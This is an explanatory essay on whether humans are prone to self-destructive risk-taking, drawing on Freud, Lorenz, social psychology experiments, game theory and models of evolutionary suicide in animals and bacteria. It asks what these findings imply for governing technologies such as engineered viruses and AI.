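# Are Humans Prone to Self-Destructive Risk-Taking, and Should That Change How Powerful Technologies Are Governed?

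## What would a self-destructive tendency be?

Many people have held that humanity has a self-destructive streak and that technology has made it dangerous. The idea is at least as old as the Greek myth of Phaethon, in which a boy insists on driving the chariot of the sun, loses control of the horses and nearly burns up the earth. In the twentieth century, nuclear weapons gave humanity a literal means of self-destruction. Scientists, historians and company heads have since extended the idea to other transformative technologies, meaning those powerful enough to change or endanger society as a whole. The usual examples are engineered viruses and artificial intelligence (AI).

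If people are prone to taking ruinous risks, that seems to be a reason for stronger safeguards, meaning rules, bodies or procedures that limit what decision-makers may do, show them the risk, or penalize them for taking it. But which safeguards would help depends on what sort of tendency it is, and the people who say it exists describe quite different ones.

In a 2017 interview with *The Times*, the physicist Stephen Hawking said that aggression had given people survival advantages since civilization began but might now destroy everyone through nuclear or biological war (Abramson, 2017, *Stephen Hawking Says Human Nature Might Finally ‘Destroy Us All’*). He also raised the idea of a world government to control the danger. In the fuller wording that CBS News carried in *Stephen Hawking*, he called aggression "hard-wired into our genes by Darwinian evolution" and urged people to control it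 by logic and reason. He did not explain in these remarks how hostility to others leads to self-destruction. A government might start a nuclear war in the false belief that it would survive. It might also build its arsenal only because a rival was building one, a different failure that hardly requires aggression.

In *Is Humanity Suicidal?*, the biologist Edward O. Wilson (1993) described what he called the juggernaut theory of human nature, which holds that genes make people so selfish that a sense of global responsibility comes too late. According to the theory, people put themselves first, then family, then tribe, with the rest of the world a distant fourth. They plan one or two generations ahead at most, and they underestimate how likely and how severe great natural disasters are. Only the first of these traits is selfishness. The second is a short planning horizon, the third is a mistake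 about facts, and none of them is a wish to die. Wilson himself concluded that humanity "is not suicidal, at least not in the sense just stated", because people had the intelligence and the time to avoid an environmental catastrophe large enough to threaten civilization.

### Harm foreseen and harm wanted

The psychologists Baumeister and Scher (1988), in *Self-Defeating Behavior Patterns Among Normal Individuals*, sorted the ways people harm themselves by whether the person foresees the harm and whether the person wants it.

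In primary self-destruction, a person foresees the harm and wants it. This is what people commonly call a death wish, and Baumeister and Scher found no clear evidence of it among normal individuals. Baumeister's lecture slides, *Pathways to Self-Destruction*, list several versions of the death wish: a Freudian instinct present in everyone, an ordinary pathology among troubled people, and a desire for punishment among people who feel guilty. Only the universal instinct would support a claim about humanity as a whole.

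In a trade-off, a person accepts a foreseen but unwanted harm for the sake of some gain, as when a smoker who knows the medical statistics lights up anyway. Trade-offs need not be foolish, since almost every worthwhile activity carries some foreseen risk. To call one reckless, we have to show that the gain was too small to justify the harm. In *When the End Justifies the Means*, Kopetz and Orehek (2015) suggested that drug use, overeating and even martyrdom can be successful self-regulation, because they can serve a person's goals. The martyr is hard to classify because he foresees his death and in a sense wants it, though for the sake of a cause. In his slides, Baumeister deals with such cases by reserving the label of intentional self-destruction for harm that is the primary goal.

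A strategy is counterproductive when it causes harm that the person following it neither foresaw nor wanted, as when a seller holds out for a better price and loses the buyer. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) describes a potentially more harmful case. Australian researchers trying to design a contraceptive virus to control mice instead produced a modified mousepox with 100 percent mortality. The virus does not affect humans, but scientists suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier.

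Baumeister and Scher were classifying the acts of individuals, so their terms need care when applied to a species. A terrorist who releases a virus may foresee and want the deaths that follow, but they are mostly other people's deaths. Humanity as a whole has harmed itself, though hardly anyone wanted the harm and most people had no say in it. The distinction between accident and intention also blurs in large undertakings. Bostrom gives the example of a nuclear arsenal on hair-trigger alert, which governments build deliberately and which creates a risk of accidental war.

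In *Nexus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari asks, "If we Sapiens are so wise, why are we so self-destructive?" He rejects the traditional answer that human nature has a fatal flaw, and thinks it is a mistake to look for the cause inside the individual. He argues that human power comes from cooperation in large networks, which shared fictions partly hold together. People who get bad information from their network will make bad decisions, however wise and kind they are. In Baumeister and Scher's terms, this is a counterproductive strategy on the scale of a society, with the error in the flow of information rather than in the brain. Disaster can also happen without any error.

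### A loss that falls on other people

The expected loss from a gamble is the size of the possible loss multiplied by its probability. A 1 percent chance of losing 100 units, whether of money or well-being, is an expected loss of 1 unit. A person who took many such gambles would lose about 1 unit per gamble on average.

Suppose a developer in a community of 1,000 people can start a project that will bring the developer 10 units. The project has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, in which case everyone in the community, including the developer, loses 100 units. The developer gains by going ahead, because the developer's own expected loss is only 1 unit. But the expected loss for the whole community is 1,000 units, far more than the 10 units the project brings in.

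The developer in this story does not want a disaster and has estimated its probability correctly. For the developer, the project is a good trade-off. It is ruinous for the community because 999 of the 1,000 units of expected loss are an external cost, the part of a harm that falls on people other than the one who decides. The project is worthwhile for the developer at any probability of disaster below 10 percent, but for the community as a whole only below 0.01 percent.

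The example leaves out the benefits that real technologies usually bring to others. If each of the other 999 people also gained about 1 unit from the project, the gains would balance the expected losses and the charge of recklessness would no longer hold. Large expected losses to others therefore do not by themselves show that a project is bad, but they do mean that the developer's willingness to go ahead is no evidence that it is good.

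Bostrom described the same problem at the largest scale. He defined an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Reducing such a risk is a global public good, which markets may undersupply because everyone benefits, including those who contribute nothing. Counting the losses to future generations makes the externality larger still, by an amount that depends on how far one discounts their welfare. Expected loss is also a less suitable guide here than in ordinary affairs, because an average over many gambles means little if humanity cannot gamble again after losing. Bostrom notes that trial and error does not work for such risks.

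### The collective trap

With one developer, at least somebody comes out ahead, but two can fall into a collective trap, a situation in which each party's best choice leads to an outcome that is worse for all of them. The standard model of this is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game in early 1950, when, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. To explain the idea to an audience of psychologists, the mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story of two prisoners who must each keep silent or confess.

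The game applies equally well to developers. Suppose A and B each have a project worth 10 units to its owner. Each project has a 6 percent chance of making both developers lose 100 units, an expected loss of 6 units each. If both projects go ahead, the expected losses add up. The table gives the expected result for each combination, with A's first and B's second.

| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
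|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −6, 4 |
| A goes ahead | 4, −6 | −2, −2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by going ahead and 0 by holding back. If B goes ahead, A gets −2 by going ahead and −6 by holding back. Going ahead is better for A in either case, and since the table is symmetrical, it is better for B too. Both therefore go ahead and end with −2, although both could have had 0. This result depends only on the order of the payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ranks them from highest to lowest as the temptation to defect alone, the reward for joint cooperation, the punishment for joint defection, and the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. Here that order is 4 > 0 > −2 > −6.

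Better information would not help A and B, who already know everything in the table. A promise would not help either unless something enforced it, because each would gain by breaking it. Repetition sometimes helps, because a player who expects to meet the other again fears retaliation, but this remedy is weak when one disaster could end the game.

Larger groups can fall into the same trap. In the community of 1,000, imagine that any number of members can start their own projects, each with a 1 percent risk of causing a disaster that can happen only once. With ten projects, the chance of disaster is about 9.6 percent, and each developer still expects to gain slightly. An eleventh project raises the chance to about 10.5 percent, which leaves even the developers worse off, on average, than if nobody had begun. Yet none of them has a selfish reason to stop, because a developer who dropped out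 would forfeit 10 units and reduce their own expected loss by less than 1.

A critic could fairly object that these people do have a flaw, because they care only about themselves. If the lone developer in the earlier example gave each stranger's loss even one-hundredth the weight of their own, the expected loss would be about 11 units, more than the gain, and the project would stop. A little concern for each person is enough when many people are at risk. If Wilson is right that people rank themselves first, then family, tribe and world, that ranking would do harm by leaving them with too little concern for strangers.

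But concern for others does not remove the trap entirely. Once about 460 members of the community have gone ahead, disaster is already so likely that one more project adds less than 10 units of expected harm across all 1,000 people combined. Even someone who counts every neighbour's loss as their own could then go ahead, on the ground that it would happen anyway. Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reasons similarly about AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He writes that if one company does not build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast", and he uses the word "trap" for the difficulty of restraining a technology that offers so much. An argument of this form is only as sound as its assumption about what the others will do, and every competitor, including Anthropic, has an interest in believing that assumption.

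### What "built-in" could mean

People who speak of a self-destructive tendency usually add that it is built into human nature. This can mean that the tendency is inherited, universal or hard to change, and a trait can have any one of these properties without the others.

An inherited trait need not be permanent, though Hawking's "hard-wired" suggests that it is. Short sight runs in families, for example, and glasses correct it. Philosophers also warn against confusing innate traits with heritable ones, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* explains. Heritability measures how much of the variation between people in a population is associated with differences in their genes. Genes largely explain why people have two legs, yet the heritability of having two legs is close to zero, because most of the few exceptions come from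 accidents. A finding that differences in risk-taking are partly heritable would therefore not show that humanity has a fixed taste for risk. If anything, it would show that some people have a stronger taste for risk than others, and the natural remedy would be to choose carefully who gets authority over dangerous technology.

Innateness may be a matter of degree. Northcott and Piccinini propose in *Conceived This Way* that a trait is innate to the degree that factors intrinsic to the organism at its origin cause it, and acquired to the degree that outside factors do.

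If the tendency is universal, selecting leaders carefully achieves little, because every candidate has it, and so do the regulators. The remedy would have to be rules that bind everyone, with some check on the people who enforce them. But a universal tendency could still be learned, if all societies taught it, and changing what they teach might then be enough.

A tendency is hard to change if it persists despite instruction, warning and experience. Such a tendency could be purely cultural, as old habits often are. Where teaching fails, it makes sense to limit what the tendency can lead to instead of trying to change it, for instance by keeping the most dangerous materials out of reach or by requiring a second person's consent. An easily changed tendency, even an inherited one, would require little more than education and better information.

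A collective trap is built-in in a different sense, because it belongs to the situation and not to the people in it. Any two people who faced the same payoffs as A and B and cared about the same things would reach the same outcome, but changing the payoffs would change it. If an authority reliably fined each developer 5 units for going ahead, A would get −1 instead of 4 when B held back, and −7 instead of −2 when B went ahead. Each developer would then do better by holding back, whatever the other did, even though neither had become a better person.

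## Do people want destruction for its own sake?

The most literal version of the claim is that people harm themselves because, at some level, they want the harm. Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, was its best-known advocate, and he came to it late in his career through a puzzle about repetition.

### Freud's death drive

Freud had long held that the mind works to reduce tension, and that people put up with pain mostly to reach satisfaction later. He called this the pleasure principle. In *Beyond the Pleasure Principle* (1922; first published in German in 1920), he collected cases that did not seem to fit. Survivors of railway accidents and of the First World War kept dreaming of the disaster and waking in terror, although Freud believed that dreams fulfil wishes. A boy of eighteen months never cried when his mother went out, but he repeatedly threw his toys away with a long "o-o-o-oh",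 which Freud took to mean "gone". Patients re-enacted their worst childhood rejections with their doctor. Some people outside treatment seemed to meet the same fate in every relationship, such as a benefactor whose protégés desert him one after another.

Freud found the dreams more convincing than the boy's behavior, because the boy might have taken pleasure in mastering his mother's absence or in getting revenge for it. He judged that enough remained unexplained to justify assuming a compulsion to repeat that is more basic than the pursuit of pleasure.

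Freud then moved to what he called speculation. If people repeat painful experiences by instinct, perhaps every instinct is an urge to restore an earlier state, as when certain fish travel far to spawn in waters where their kind once lived. He reasoned that because life arose from lifeless matter, the earliest state is lifelessness, and so "the goal of all life is death". To explain why living things still struggle to survive, he proposed that an organism is determined to die only in its own way and therefore resists anything that would kill it sooner. He thought the sexual instincts oppose this urge towards death, because they prolong life by producing new organisms.

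Freud's inference from repeating pain to seeking death is weak. A soldier who relives a bombardment in his sleep is not trying to be bombarded again. Freud knew that his theory went far beyond observation, and he wrote that he was not convinced of it and did not know how far he believed it. He discussed the biologist August Weismann's view that single-celled organisms are potentially immortal and that natural death arose only later, in larger organisms. If Weismann was right, a death instinct could not date from the beginning of life, though Freud considered the matter unsettled. The theory does not predict a desire for catastrophe, because it holds that organisms seek to die in their own way, and so they should avoid war as firmly as any other accident.

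By the time of *Civilization and Its Discontents* (1930), Freud had lost most of his doubts about the death drive. He wrote that he could no longer think in any other way, but admitted that his grounds were mainly theoretical. He now argued that the drive becomes visible when part of it turns outward as aggression, so that the organism destroys something else instead of itself. When society blocks that aggression, it turns back inward and becomes conscience and guilt. In a 1937 letter to Marie Bonaparte, he suggested that all aggression might have pointed outward at the start of life, but added that this might be wrong. If it were right, violence towards others could be explained without a death drive.

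*Why War?* (Freud and Einstein, 1932) applied the theory to international conflict. Einstein argued for a world authority and, in the same letter, asked why propaganda could so easily rouse people to sacrifice their lives. He answered that man has within him "a lust for hatred and destruction". Freud agreed entirely, but he thought this lust was one of many motives for war, some of them noble, and that it hardly ever acted alone. He conceded that his theory might look like "a kind of mythology" and asked whether physics did not also become one in the end.

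Freud held that the death drive never appears by itself, and that it produces cruelty when directed outward and guilt when directed inward. Almost any behaviour is compatible with such a drive, so observations could hardly refute it. By contrast, astronomers could have refuted Einstein's theory of gravity during the eclipse of 1919, because it predicted how far starlight should bend near the sun. Most later analysts abandoned the death drive, although Melanie Klein and her followers built much of their account of infancy on it.

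### An aggressive instinct, or a badly built brain

The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz also believed that aggression comes from an inner pressure, but he didn't attribute it to a wish to die. In his 1963 book *On Aggression*, he described fighting between members of a species as useful because it spreads animals out over the land and its food. He also thought that the urge to fight builds up until something releases it, and that civilized people have too few harmless outlets, which would make a long peace dangerous.

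Scott (1968), in *That Old-Time Aggression*, accepted that fighting has useful functions but found no bodily process, comparable to the one behind hunger, that could build up pressure to fight. When an animal's cells use up blood sugar, the change stimulates centres in the brain, the stomach contracts, and the animal becomes readier to eat. A cat reacts much as if it were angry when an experimenter electrically stimulates its hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, but it stays quiet without stimulation. The brain can prolong and magnify the response to a blow, but Scott saw no mechanism that would produce the first stimulus from within. He also doubted that natural selection would favour an animal that picked fights for no reason.

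Animals that live alone become more ready to fight. Lorenz's theory could explain this, but so could their no longer being used to company. Scott thought that social order mattered more than any inner store of aggression. The violent baboons that researchers observed at the London Zoo were strangers to one another, while baboons in undisturbed groups on the South African plains kept their fighting within a dominance order and directed it mainly at predators.

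The anthropologist J. L. Fischer, who reviewed Lorenz's book in 1968, thought Lorenz was basically right that human aggression is instinctive, but that he tended to underrate culture. Aggression can be instinctive without building up like water behind a dam, since a person may be born with a capacity for rage and still need a provocation. In *On Human Nature* (1978), Wilson compared aggression to a mix of chemicals that needs a catalyst to react. He agreed with Richard Sipes, who held that war and combative sports rise and fall together. If aggression built up as Lorenz described, the sports should have released it and made war less common.

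In *The Ghost in the Machine* (1967), the writer Arthur Koestler blamed human destructiveness on the brain's anatomy. He argued that the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that supports reasoning, had evolved so quickly in humans that it never gained proper control of the older, emotional parts. He based this on the work of the neuroscientist Paul MacLean, who described the brain as three successive brains, one on top of another. Koestler hoped chemists would find a drug to repair the fault.

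The main objection is that brains did not evolve by adding new layers to old ones. *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (2020), by Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen, explains that other vertebrates have the same basic brain regions and that evolution has modified all of them. Koestler's observations about history do not depend on his account of the brain. He thought that selfish violence had killed far fewer people than devotion to a church, a nation or a cause. But a devoted soldier generally wants victory and accepts that he may die for it, so he is making a trade-off.

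### What self-defeating people are after

These theories drew on patients, animals and the history of war. Baumeister and Scher instead reviewed social psychology research on 12 patterns of self-defeating behaviour in normal people. The patterns included substance abuse, choking under pressure, and self-handicapping, in which people create an obstacle for themselves so that they have an excuse if they fail.

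In the trade-offs Baumeister and Scher found, people usually accepted long-term harm and risk for a short-term benefit, especially when they felt bad or were acutely aware of themselves. People who used counterproductive strategies usually misjudged their abilities or the consequences of their actions. The absence of clear evidence for a death wish is informative because psychologists had studied a wide range of behaviour. However, Baumeister and Scher counted types of behaviour rather than people, so their result puts no upper limit on how many individuals have such a wish.

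A fishing game that Baumeister and two colleagues ran in 2001 shows how distress can lead to self-defeat. Players earned money by catching fish, but they had to leave enough in the water to keep up the stock. The experimenters led some of the distressed players to believe that their mood could not change for a while. Among players who generally expected to be able to lift their own moods, those who were led to believe this left about 111 fish on average and earned 216 cents. Those who thought their mood could still improve left about 47 fish and earned 164 cents. Distressed players seem to have grabbed fish to feel better rather than to lose, since those who thought it would not improve their mood held back.

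Most later reviews also suggest that people want the benefits of harmful behavior, not the harm itself. Jennifer Crocker and Lora Park concluded in *The costly pursuit of self-esteem* (2004) that people who strive to prove their worth often get a brief emotional lift but damage their learning, relationships and health.

*Making Sense of Misfortune* (Callan, Kay and Dawtry, 2014) proposes that people sometimes choose harm because they feel they deserve it. The researchers asked people on a British university campus to peel off a label that revealed, at random, whether they had won or lost £3. Among the 74 people included in the results, the losers reported lower self-esteem and a stronger belief that they deserved bad outcomes. In further studies, feelings of deserving bad outcomes helped explain the link between low self-esteem and several kinds of self-defeat, including thoughts of self-harm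 and choosing to receive negative feedback during an ability test. The paper also cites an older experiment in which some participants were assigned at random to eat a worm, and a large majority of them still chose the worm when they were then offered something less unpleasant.

These people foresaw the harm and chose it, which is closer to primary self-destruction than anything in the 1988 review. But Callan and colleagues favour the explanation that they accepted the unpleasantness to protect their belief that the world is orderly and that people get what they deserve. The stakes were also low, and several of the later results are correlations, so they are weak evidence that people want destruction for its own sake.

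### Suicide

Suicide is the most serious evidence that people can seek their own death, and a review of non-clinical individuals largely leaves it out. *The Evolutionary Puzzle of Suicide* (Aubin, Berlin and Kornreich, 2013) notes that investigations after suicides find a mental disorder in the vast majority of cases. *Choosing Death Over Survival* (Chatterjee and Rai, 2021) gives a worldwide rate of 10.6 suicides per 100,000 people a year, or about 1.4 percent of all deaths.

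Researchers disagree about how to explain suicide. Some see it as an attempt to escape psychological pain. Others emphasize a person's belief that they are a burden on their family, a belief that depression tends to exaggerate. According to a third account, many suicide attempts are appeals for help, and the deaths are unintended. Chatterjee and Rai object that suicide and accidental death after self-harm have different risk factors, which suggests that many of the deaths were not accidents. Aubin and colleagues think that some suicides serve no function and happen when useful mental mechanisms malfunction. They describe most of the proposed explanations, including their own, as largely speculative.

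People do sometimes intend their own deaths, but a person who seeks relief from pain does not want destruction for its own sake. These explanations of suicide also don't imply a wish to harm anyone else, so suicide rates do not measure how many people would welcome a general catastrophe.

### Paying to hurt others

Economists have looked for destructive wishes more directly by letting people destroy one another's money. Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald reported one such experiment in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001). Participants gambled in groups of four, and some also received a bonus they had not earned. Each person could then pay to "burn" the others' money anonymously, at a price that varied between 2 and 25 percent of the amount destroyed. Nearly two-thirds of the participants burned some.

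This result is evidence against the assumption that people care only about their own income. It is weaker evidence that people love destruction, because participants tended to burn more of the money of those who were richer, which suggests envy or resentment of an unfair advantage. Some may also have burned others' money because they expected others to burn theirs.

Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh tried to remove such reasons in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (2009). In their game, two players could each destroy part of the other's money but gained nothing by doing so. In one version, players also lost money at random, so a victim could not tell whether the other player was to blame. Players destroyed money in almost 40 percent of their decisions in that version, and much less often when the victim could see who was responsible. Envy and revenge explain this less easily, and a small pleasure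 in nastiness may be the best explanation left. But the sums were small, the money came from the experimenters, and players had little to do except destroy or refrain. They were not trying to harm themselves, and they may have destroyed money partly because they thought that was the point of the game.

In 2023 the political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux published *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, which reports eight studies of Americans. They measured the need for chaos by agreement with statements such as "I think society should be burned to the ground". People who scored high were more willing to share hostile rumours about politicians, whichever party the rumours hurt. In 2019 the journalist Thomas Edsall had reported in *The New York Times*, from an early draft of the paper, that 24 percent of respondents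 agreed with the statement about burning society and 40 percent agreed with letting political and social institutions "all burn".

There are good reasons to doubt that people meant those answers literally. If they did, destructive wishes would be common. Petersen and his colleagues trace the need for chaos to people who crave status, feel shut out, and see the fall of the existing order as a way to rise. In 2021 Arceneaux and other researchers, including Petersen and Osmundsen, analysed surveys from Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some high scorers seemed to want to tear society down so they could rebuild it, while others seemed to enjoy destruction for its own sake. Someone who agrees that institutions should burn may also just be angry with the government. The outcome that high scores predicted in the American studies was a willingness to pass on rumours, which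 is much less serious than violence.

Careless and joking answers also distort survey results, and the problem is worse for rarer attitudes. Suppose nobody in a sample wants society destroyed, but 4 percent of respondents click at random and half of those land on "agree". The survey results will then show 2 percent wanting it destroyed. Questionnaires can show that discontent is widespread, but they are almost useless for finding the very few people who would act on a wish for destruction.

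### One person in a million

Those few could still matter. In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) asked who would choose to cause a global catastrophe if they had the means, and concluded that most terrorists and most governments would not. Nationalist movements need their nation to survive, and regimes that want to rule the world need the world to survive. The exceptions Torres lists include apocalyptic believers who think the world must perish to be saved, and extreme environmentalists who think humans must go extinct to protect other life. They also include people who accept a version of negative utilitarianism, the view that morality aims to minimize suffering, and conclude that it would be best if nobody existed to suffer. All of these people would use destruction to achieve something else. Torres's remaining human example, the lone killer who wants as many others as possible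 to die with him, comes closest to wanting destruction for its own sake.

The harm to victims is the same whatever the motive. Suppose one person in a million wants mass destruction and 100,000 people have the means to cause it. The expected number of people with both the wish and the means is 0.1, and the chance that there is at least one is just under 10 percent. A survey of 10,000 people would probably miss a wish this rare, because the expected number of respondents who have it is only 0.01.

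The one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration. The calculation also assumes that people with the means to cause mass destruction are as likely as anyone else to want it. Careful selection of these people would lower the expected number. But people who want mass destruction may look for ways to cause it, and if they were ten times as likely as others to obtain the means, the expected number would rise from 0.1 to 1. Even without that difference, if a new set of 100,000 people replaced the old one every ten years, the expected total over fifty years would be 0.5.

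The calculation also assumes that one person is enough to cause a disaster. If the act required two holders, and the 100,000 were paired at random, the expected number of pairs in which both wanted destruction would be about one in 20 million. That figure depends on random pairing, so it doesn't hold if one holder can recruit or deceive another. Even if one person is enough, a holder who wants destruction might lose heart or bungle the attempt, so the expected number of disasters is lower than the expected number of people who want one.

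Mistakes could be a larger danger than malice. Torres imagines 500 people who all want civilization to survive, but who each have a button that would destroy it and a 1 percent chance per decade of pressing it by accident. The chance that at least one of them presses it within ten years is about 99 percent.

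## Could evolution have produced ruinous risk-taking?

Evolution makes a universal death wish unlikely, because everyone descends from ancestors who lived long enough to have children. But natural selection can favour traits that help individuals while ruining their population, as well as gambles that usually fail. Darwin wrote that natural selection "will never produce in a being anything injurious to itself", a belief that Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, treat as long abandoned.

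### Why a drive to die does not spread

A gene that always made its carriers kill themselves before reproducing would vanish within a generation. *The Meaning of Death* (Reece, Pollitt and colleagues, 2011) discusses this problem in malaria parasites, some of which seem to destroy themselves in an orderly way. Such a trait can last only if some carriers never act on it and benefit from the deaths of those that do.

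Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favors self-sacrifice when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the reproduction an individual gives up, *b* is the extra reproduction another individual gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is one half, so an animal that gives up two offspring must help its sibling have more than four extra. Parasites that descend from a single cell are genetically identical, so *r* is 1 and the others need only gain more offspring than the individual gives up. Even there, Reece and colleagues warn that altruism is an untested explanation and that the parasites' deaths may be a by-product.

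Hamilton's rule can explain why a parent runs into a burning house to save a child, but it does not account for the general urge to die that Freud proposed, because most human deaths do not help close relatives.

Earlier writers thought that death might benefit the species instead. Lucretius argued that it makes room for the next generation, and some of Darwin's contemporaries explained ageing the same way. *Does senescence promote fitness in Caenorhabditis elegans by causing death?*, a paper about a small roundworm, gives the standard reply. If all the animals in a population died on schedule to save food, a mutant that kept living and breeding would leave more descendants than the rest. Its kind would take over, even if the whole population then starved. Selection therefore eliminates altruists that die for the group, even when losing them destroys the group.

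### How adaptation can end in extinction

Biologists call the extreme case evolutionary suicide. *Evolutionary suicide* (2005), a review of the theory, uses the term for cases where a population that could sustain itself evolves until it no longer can.

Parvinen and Dieckmann show how this can happen with a model of consumers that live on a single resource, such as birds eating fish. Each bird hunts with intensity *s*, and *N* is the density of fish. The birds' population grows at the rate *esN* − *m* − *kC*, where *e* measures how well they turn food into offspring, *m* is their natural death rate, and *kC* is the extra death rate from competition among *C* birds. When the population is steady, this rate is zero.

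Suppose a mutant hunts with a higher intensity, *s*′. It faces the same fish and the same competitors as the other birds, so its growth rate is *e*(*s*′ − *s*)*N*. That is positive whenever *s*′ is greater than *s*, so harder hunting always spreads, however few fish remain. In a population of 10,000 birds, one that catches 10 percent more than its neighbours keeps all of the extra catch but adds only 0.001 percent to the total catch.

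As each new type takes over, the fish become scarcer. The model also assumes that fish breed poorly when they are scarce, so below a certain density the stock cannot replace itself. The evolution is gradual, and for many generations the birds and fish settle into a new balance after each change. Eventually hunting passes the point beyond which no balance is possible, and both populations suddenly collapse. Even just before the collapse, a bird that hunted less would have left fewer offspring than its neighbours.

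This is the same collective trap as that of the two developers, with births instead of payoffs. It can also arise between species. In *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*, a plant and the fungus on its roots normally exchange nutrients, but under some conditions each gains by depriving the other. Whichever does more damage has a short-term advantage, and the damage escalates until both die out.

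These models show that evolutionary suicide is possible, but not that it is common. *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics, Promotes Even Distribution of Individuals* (Parvinen and Brännström, 2016) models animals that compete for sites, such as mites looking for a honey bee to live on. Selection usually favoured avoiding crowded sites, which made the population steadier, and only occasionally led to extinction. In *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* (Hin and de Roos, 2019), a predator's evolution drives it extinct unless the adults also eat their own young.

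Cases in nature are hard to identify, because a population that died out rarely leaves a record of which trait caused its extinction. Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, mentions possible examples of a milder conflict, in which selection on individuals raises a species' risk of extinction, including large bodies in mammals and self-fertilization in plants.

### Bacteria that ruin themselves

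The laboratory evidence is better. When starved, cells of the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* cooperate to survive. Tens of thousands of them exchange chemical signals and gather into a mound, where a small minority turn into hardy spores. Some mutants that are poor at making the signals produce few or no spores on their own, but among normal cells they exploit the others' signals and produce more than their share.

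Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer tested what happens when such cheaters spread. According to their laboratory's page *MyxoEE-2*, they mixed each of three different cheaters with normal cells, at 1 percent cheaters to 99 percent cooperators, and put the mixtures through five cycles of growth in rich broth followed by five days of starvation. Their 2003 paper, *Competitive Fates of Bacterial Social Parasites*, reported that some cheaters became common without doing much harm. Others caused a crash and died out while the cooperators survived, and in some cases the entire population went extinct. According to *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, later experiments have repeatedly found the same rapid spread of cheaters, with some crashes and extinctions.

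The harmful trait in this experiment spread because it helped the individuals that carried it, which is the essential step in evolutionary suicide. But the cultures were well mixed, so a cheater could exploit every cooperator in the flask. In soil, cooperators from a nearby patch might recolonize the ground after a crash. Evolution also produced a remedy when one cheater mutated into a new cooperator, which the researchers named Phoenix. Its cheating parent could not exploit it.

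Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018), in *Ecological suicide in microbes*, found a faster collapse in another soil bacterium, *Paenibacillus*. They grew it in a medium with 1 percent sugar, which it turned into acids. The pH fell from neutral to about 4, and after 24 hours no viable cells remained. A buffer that limited the change in acidity saved the bacteria, and so did moderate doses of antibiotic, alcohol or salt, because they slowed the growth that was producing the acid.

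Ratzke and colleagues then screened 119 soil strains and tested 21 of those that changed the acidity most. Five of the 21 killed themselves in this way, which is a high rate, but the strains had been chosen because they were likely to do so. The researchers suspected that burning sugar quickly benefits the individual bacterium even when it destroys the population, but they did not test this. Their experiment shows that bacteria can cause their own extinction, but not how this behavior evolved.

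The bacteria are not evidence that humans could commit ecological suicide, because bacteria, unlike people, cannot foresee the acid, agree on a limit or fine a neighbour who exceeds it. In *Consumed to death*, a popular account of the work, Ratzke and Denk nevertheless compare the bacteria to people who pollute although they know the consequences. *Parallels and promising directions in the study of genetic, cultural, and moral evolution* (2018) suggests that farming, cities and technological warfare could plausibly lead to ecological suicide too, and perhaps they could.

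Natural selection also can't have spread a taste for nuclear weapons, because the first nuclear test took place in 1945, only about three human generations ago. Practices can spread that fast because firms and governments copy successful rivals. Whether those practices are ruinous depends on history and competition far more than on genes. Evolution could still have produced an older tendency toward risk-taking that was useful, or at least survivable, until people acquired more dangerous tools.

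### When a long shot is the best chance

One such tendency might be a readiness to gamble when only a few can win. Suppose a young male animal can expect 0.1 offspring if he avoids fights. If he challenges a dominant rival, he has an 80 percent chance of dying without offspring and a 20 percent chance of winning and fathering two, for an average of 0.4. Selection favours the challenge, even though it will probably kill him. If he could already expect one offspring without fighting, selection would favour avoiding the fight.

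In *Competitiveness, risk taking, and violence*, the psychologists Wilson and Daly (1985) used this logic to explain what they called the young male syndrome. In species where some males father many offspring and others none, males have more to win and lose by competing than females do. Wilson and Daly therefore expected dangerous competition mainly from young men, especially those whose circumstances suggested they would fail to reproduce. They examined homicides in Detroit in 1972 and found that both killers and victims were often young, unmarried, unemployed men. Many of the killings grew out of trivial quarrels in which the men's standing was at stake.

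PsyPost's *The evolutionary psychology of mass shootings* (2015) reports Wilson and Daly's finding that in the United States in 1975, boys and girls were equally likely to be murdered at age ten, but by their twenties men were six times as likely to be murdered as women. The pattern was similar in Chicago in 2003, where men made up 87 percent of 598 murder victims. In *Killing the competition* (1990), Daly and Wilson reported that men kill one another far more often than women do in every society with relevant records. Married men were less likely to kill than unmarried men, but young men had unusually high rates whether or not they were married.

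The sex difference is about as well established as anything in the study of violence. Its evolutionary explanation is harder to test, because a man who kills over an insult might instead have learned that backing down would hurt him. The age pattern is less uniform. The criminologist Mike Males, in *Age, Poverty, Homicide, and Gun Homicide* (2015), found that among Californians the peak in youth persisted only in populations with high poverty. This counts against the view that young men are violent by nature, but less so against Wilson and Daly, who expected the most violence from men with poor prospects.

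History is stronger evidence that circumstances matter. In *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (2003), the criminologist Manuel Eisner collected estimates of European homicide rates. In the late Middle Ages, many places had 20 or more killings per 100,000 people a year. By the mid-twentieth century, the typical rate was about 1. Europe had many young men throughout this period. If they inherited a disposition to lethal contests, institutions and customs suppressed most of its effects.

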